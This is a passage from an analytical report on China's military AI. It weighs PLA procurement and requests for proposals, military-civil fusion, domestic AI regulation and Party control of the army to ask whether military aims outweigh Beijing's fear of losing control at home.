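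The number of PLA procurement notices from May to December rose from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024, and their total value rose by 12.5 per cent. The study reports the increase in the number of notices as 16 per cent, but its own figures give 20 per cent.

The purchases cover all three of the plan's military uses. For command, a CETC institute in Nanjing won $5.1 million to build an information system based on big data, and Northwestern Polytechnical University won about $167,000 for a decision system that combines people and machines. For simulation, the satellite data company PIESAT won $222,111 for virtual drone training. The most notable equipment purchase was the TB-001, a medium-sized combat drone that Sichuan Tengden sold to the PLA Rocket Force, which has flown it around Japan and Taiwan. The sale is one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying the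 PLA with a complete military system, but Tengden's founder had been deputy director of a state aircraft design institute.

The PLA also contracts with universities. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 15 contracts and Tsinghua seven. East China Normal University, which an Australian tracker of defence ties had rated low risk, won five, including one for software that helps unmanned vehicles interpret their surroundings. These contracts are the strongest evidence that part of the 2017 plan has been carried out. The contract notices don't show whether the software worked or whether any unit still uses it.

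They also cannot show that fusion policy deserves the credit. Seventy-three of the nontraditional vendors date from 2015 to 2017, when the strategy was new and the procurement website had just opened. Those were also boom years for Chinese technology companies, and some of these firms would have looked for military customers under any policy. Lee (2025), in *The Role of Military-Civil Fusion in PLA Strategy*, credits the strategy with speeding up PLA modernization. McFaul and colleagues, with far more data on AI suppliers, say it is unclear whether fusion caused the trends they found. Their position is safer because nobody can compare these trends with what would have happened without the policy.

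### Priorities and results

Beijing now uses the term "military-civil fusion" less in public, and CSET does not know why. *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion* (QOSHE, reposted from The Diplomat) argues that officials dropped the phrase because it had become an irritant in relations with Washington, but carried on with the strategy. The 15th Five-Year Plan of March 2026 supports this argument. According to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank critical of Beijing, the plan links high-tech industry to new combat capabilities under the heading of "national strategic integration". Cheung's *Back to the Future* (2025) describes that approach as opaque and still in its infancy. Xi used similar wording in 2017, when he told the Party Congress to build "integrated national strategies and strategic capabilities".

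Xi Jinping heads the military-civil fusion commission himself, had the strategy written into the Party's constitution, and has kept it going under another name. These actions show that he wants civilian technology in the army, and they are better evidence of his priorities than anything in *PLA Daily*. They also help connect the views of PLA authors to those of the top leadership, which the essays alone could not do. They are weaker evidence of his motive. Kania and Laskai read the attention as a sign of weakness, because a procurement system that worked would not need a national campaign to fix it.

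The PLA buys AI from suppliers beyond its old state contractors, mostly in small amounts, but those contractors still get the largest contracts and most of the work on major weapons. War on the Rocks attributes the slow pace of reform partly to a political system that rewards patronage over professional merit. If that is right, another commission or a simpler licence will do little to speed reform.

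## Do military aims outweigh the fear of losing control at home?

Beijing clearly wants AI for its army. Whether this outweighs its fear of losing control at home depends on whether the test is what leaders stress in public, what they spend money on, or which concern gives way when the two conflict. Beijing could often praise military AI and spend heavily on it, yet refuse to field a system that might weaken the Party's control of the army.

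### What leaders stress

The State Council, China's cabinet, gave more space to order at home than to defence in its 2017 AI plan. The short defence passage follows longer ones on social governance and public safety, which call for biometric identification, video analysis and AI products for the police. The State Council wrote that AI has an "irreplaceable role" (DigiChina's translation) in maintaining social stability, because it can detect changes in a group's mood and let officials react early. It also warned that AI could disrupt employment, privacy and the law, and affect social stability itself, so it wants AI development to be safe, reliable and controllable.

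Most of these passages treat AI as a way to strengthen control, so it is misleading to weigh military hopes against domestic fears. Beijing saw AI partly as a domestic opportunity from the start. Kania noted in 2017 that the Party wanted AI for policing, censorship and "smart Party building".

The fear of losing control is easier to find in the rules for public AI, which Singer and Sheehan trace in Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025). Officials worried first about recommendation algorithms, because a personalized feed can displace the Party's chosen top stories. Rules that took effect in March 2022 required platforms to promote "positive energy", and rules from January 2023 required labels on deepfakes. In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, proposed that generative AI companies guarantee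 the truth and accuracy of all their training data and output, which no company could have done. The final version, the Interim Measures of July 2023, was softer but still burdensome. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content, both visibly and in the file's metadata.

In April 2025 Xi warned a Politburo study session that AI could bring unprecedented risks and challenges. In a July 2026 address to the Politburo, he asked for both military AI and Party control of the army. Xi routinely speaks of both development and security, so either side of the argument can quote him, and counting the quotations would prove little.

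The civilian rules hardly apply to the PLA. The Interim Measures cover generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt organizations that develop or use the technology without offering such services. They therefore don't cover a staff officer who drafts orders with a model on a closed military network. Beijing can censor chatbots and automate command posts without giving up much of either goal.

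Military aims and domestic control both affect companies that serve the PLA and the public. Probasco and colleagues found PLA requests for models from DeepSeek, whose public chatbot has to satisfy the censors. A model trained to avoid Taiwanese politics could analyse the subject poorly. But DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the learned numbers that determine their behaviour, so military engineers could retrain the models to get round this.

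### What the state spends

China's official defence budget rose from about $22 billion in 2003 to $231 billion in 2024, according to Heath's *The Chinese Military's Doubtful Combat Readiness* (2025), a paper for RAND. It was $249 billion in 2025, according to Heath's *The Chinese Military Is Built for Politics, Not Fighting Wars* (2026). Heath adds that China has spent more on internal security than on defence since 2011. Probasco and colleagues also say that internal security has cost more in recent years, but they cite press reports from 2011 and 2022, which are weak evidence for the years since.

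Even up-to-date budget totals wouldn't show how much goes to AI. Internal security budgets pay for ordinary policing, courts and prisons, which a country of 1.4 billion people would need under any government. Defence budgets pay for ships, fuel and salaries. A larger police budget also doesn't mean that police AI projects are displacing military ones.

### What the PLA asks for

Requests for proposal are more specific. Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, using the same method as CSET's study of award notices. They then read a large subset themselves, checking machine translations against the Chinese originals. Their study focuses on command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting, and leaves most requests for robots, autonomous vehicles, chips and satellites to later papers.

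The data have serious limits. Like the award notices, they omit classified purchases and don't show whether the products worked. The team found no requests for major weapons, and many of the requests involve small sums and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests experiments. Probasco and colleagues also chose not to count requests by task, because many are vague or cover several tasks at once, so any "emphasis" they report is their judgement from reading the documents. Other researchers can't easily check that judgement, since the documents are no longer online and the team withholds citations to them because they are sensitive.

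They report that the PLA emphasizes countering American strengths at sea and in space. American submarines are harder to detect than Chinese ones, and the PLA asked for software to recognize underwater targets from their sound, improve torpedo homing and build three-dimensional images of small objects underwater. It also wanted data on the sea's temperature and salinity, which change the path of sound through water, and on its background noise, which software needs as a baseline for detecting submarines.

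The PLA asked for algorithms to calculate satellites' orbits, predict what they carry and interfere with their signals. Some of these requests are so short that "algorithm" may mean ordinary orbital mechanics rather than AI. The submarine requests are better evidence that parts of the PLA are preparing to fight the United States, because a police force would have little apparent use for them.

Other requests do serve internal security. One was for portable deepfake systems for use in Tibet. Another required such systems to work alongside translation loudspeakers, public-address drones and vehicle-mounted speakers. Probasco and colleagues suggest that fake media could be used to manipulate opinion in Tibet, though they don't know how any unit has used it. A request for facial recognition included visitor terminals that exchange data with the police. Another required storage for at least five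 million faces, more than twice the number of people in the PLA, although one person may account for several images.

Several requests may target the PLA's own personnel. One describes a tool to screen the online activity of thousands of people for gambling, gaming and the use of VPNs, which can get round China's internet controls. Another would score "personnel" by the dangerous websites they have registered on. The wording often does not make clear whether the targets are soldiers, civilians or foreigners. If they are soldiers, the monitoring serves both aims, since an officer with gambling debts is a discipline problem for the Party and a possible recruit for a foreign spy.

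This study gives no counts by task, so it can't show how much of the PLA's demand for AI concerns war and how much concerns domestic control. Such counts would still leave out most domestic demand, because police forces and local governments buy their own surveillance tools.

### Who gives the order?

Military aims and the Party's fear of losing control are most likely to conflict inside the army's chain of command. Kania warned that a Party army may have trouble using AI if anyone sees it as a challenge to the Party's authority. Her example was a pair of chatbots, made by Turing Robot and Microsoft, that Tencent shut down in 2017 after they criticized the Party, including by calling it "corrupt and incompetent". Tencent lost little by removing them, but the Party would lose far more if it gave up a system that helps win battles.

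Kania thought the PLA's habit of centralizing decisions could either encourage or discourage its use of AI. Its senior commanders sometimes practise "skip-echelon command", bypassing intermediate officers to direct a small unit or even a single weapon. AI could appeal to such commanders because it would let them follow more units at once and rely less on subordinates they distrust. Probasco and colleagues likewise suspect that the PLA wants decision-support software partly because it doesn't trust its officers' judgement. But commanders who won't delegate to subordinates may not delegate to machines either, and Kania thought that fear of losing control could hold the leadership back.

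Whether military aims outweigh the fear of losing control probably depends on whether the software is used at headquarters or in the weapons themselves. A program that advises a headquarters concentrates power there, whereas a drone that picks its own targets makes a decision that headquarters would otherwise make. One PLA request sought a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles, which would suit a commander who wants to centralize control. If the Party's worry about control shapes military AI, such systems should spread faster than weapons that act on their own.

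Speed is a harder problem. Heath's 2025 paper describes how a political commissar shares command of each unit with its commander, while a party committee oversees all important decisions. Commanders have sought committee approval before surfacing a malfunctioning submarine and before rescuing stranded fishermen. Software that selects a target in seconds leaves no time to seek approval. A committee could instead approve rules beforehand, such as where a drone swarm may attack and what it may hit, but it would have to accept that it could not intervene once the swarm was out of contact.

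Heath's paper doesn't deal with AI, but it shows what the Party has done so far when political control and fighting efficiency conflict. The 2020 regulations on political work promise better combat readiness, as every version since 1930 has done, but they also strengthen the authority of the CMC and the party committees. Troops spend up to 40 per cent of their training time on political subjects. In the Second World War, Stalin demoted the Red Army's commissars when divided command was causing defeats. Heath considers a similar step in the PLA one sign that it was putting combat first, and he sees no such shift.

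Some researchers expect the PLA's rigid command structure to change. Air Force Times' *China's military may discard its rigid command structure, report warns* describes RAND work on that possibility, though the same researchers call regime survival the PLA's "first and primary responsibility". The Party may also find ways to use AI for political control. Kania found one Chinese article that imagined AI taking over part of a commissar's job by doing ideological work and psychological counselling in small, scattered units.

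### The purges

Xi's purges also bear on this question, because removing experienced commanders can protect his authority but weaken the PLA's ability to fight. In January 2026, the Party removed Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the head of the CMC's Joint Staff Department. Eli Tirk's *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars* reports that foreign analysts disagree about the reason. Some think Xi saw the generals as obstacles to the PLA's goals for 2027, which would make the purge a military measure, while others see a struggle over political influence. Tirk thinks both motives are possible. He expects the purge to hamper the CMC and the regional commands in running large joint operations, but to do little harm to frontline units.

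The purges' effect on AI can only be inferred. The Joint Staff Department was an early advocate of AI in joint command, according to Kania, so losing its chief could delay systems meant for the highest headquarters. Officers who have seen colleagues removed for corruption may also hesitate to sign contracts with small, unfamiliar companies. But a shortage of experienced joint commanders makes software that can draft plans more attractive. Earlier purges did not stop the PLA from buying AI. AI-related award notices rose in 2024, after Xi had begun removing Rocket Force commanders and had dismissed the defence minister, Li Shangfu. The January 2026 purge reached higher, however, and the notices are too early to show its effect.

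### Rival accounts of Beijing's priorities

The best argument that military competition comes first starts from the PLA's targets. Tirk reads them as requiring an army that could force unification with Taiwan by 2027 despite American intervention, an intelligentized force by 2035 and the world's strongest military by 2049. He argues that these goals do little to make the PLA better at suppressing unrest. The People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force that helped suppress the Hong Kong protests, is mainly responsible for that, which leaves the PLA free to prepare for war.

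Tirk makes a strong case about the PLA's job but a weaker one about Beijing's priorities, because the Armed Police are evidence of how seriously the leadership takes unrest. In 2018 the Party took them out of the State Council's chain of command and put them solely under the CMC. Tirk explains that it wanted to stop provincial leaders from using them for their own ends, as Bo Xilai had tried to do in 2012. The leadership was guarding against rivals within the Party as well as protesters.

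Heath argues that regime security comes first even for the PLA. He notes that Chinese leaders have judged a major war unlikely since the 1980s, yet they have built a powerful modern military. He argues they did so because carriers, stealth aircraft and parades raise national pride and make the Party look competent. When leaders list the main threats to Party rule, they name corruption, unemployment, crime and subversion, and scarcely mention Taiwan. Heath (2025), in *China's National Security*, adds that the authorities see Taiwan mainly as a political problem. Wirth (2025), in *The Transformation of the Chinese People's Liberation Army into a 'World-class Military'*, a study for the German institute SWP, agrees that the need for a loyal army dominates defence policy.

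Heath is more convincing on how the Party controls the army than on why it buys weapons. He points out that no PLA academy has published a study of how to defeat American forces, but he accepts that a secret plan probably exists. The requests for submarine-detection software also fit badly with his account, since software that sorts underwater noise has no use in a military parade. Preparing for war and keeping power at home also overlap more than he allows. Losing a war over Taiwan could threaten the Party's hold on power, so even a leader who cared only about staying in power might want an army that could win it.

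Singer and Sheehan doubt that Beijing ranks military aims and control at home in a fixed order. In their account, Chinese leaders loosen control over AI when they feel technologically behind or the economy needs help, and tighten it when they feel strong.

| Period | Leaders' view of Chinese AI | Economy | Approach to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Growth of about 6.5 per cent a year | Few rules, heavy investment |
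| 2020 to late 2022 | Largely caught up | 8.4 per cent growth in 2021 | Fines, investigations and new rules on content |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after ChatGPT | 3.1 per cent growth in 2022 | Softer rules |
| From early 2025 | Confident again, after DeepSeek | Weak | Early signs of tightening |

The clearest conflict between control and development that Singer and Sheehan describe came in 2023, when Beijing loosened its draft rules on generative AI. Chinese scholars had criticized the draft in public, and Baidu and other companies had lobbied quietly against it. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planner, signed the final version second, after the internet regulator, a sign of the commission's growing influence. Zhang Linghan, a Chinese legal scholar, titled an analysis of the change with a Party saying, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat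 to security." Singer and Sheehan attribute the retreat to a weak economy and the shock of ChatGPT, not to the needs of the PLA. The episode is evidence that Beijing will trade some control for growth and technological progress, but it does not show that military ambition outweighs control.

By Singer and Sheehan's own figures, economic growth was steady between 2017 and 2020, while leaders still thought China was behind in AI. This suggests that confidence and growth diverged before 2025, the year Singer and Sheehan say they first did. Policy from 2017 to 2020 was permissive, so confidence looks like the stronger influence, though four periods are too few to be sure. If it is, controls should tighten now even with a weak economy, and some have. The Carnegie Endowment cites reports that provincial officials screen DeepSeek's potential investors and that some of its staff have surrendered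 their passports because they have access to information that could count as state secrets.
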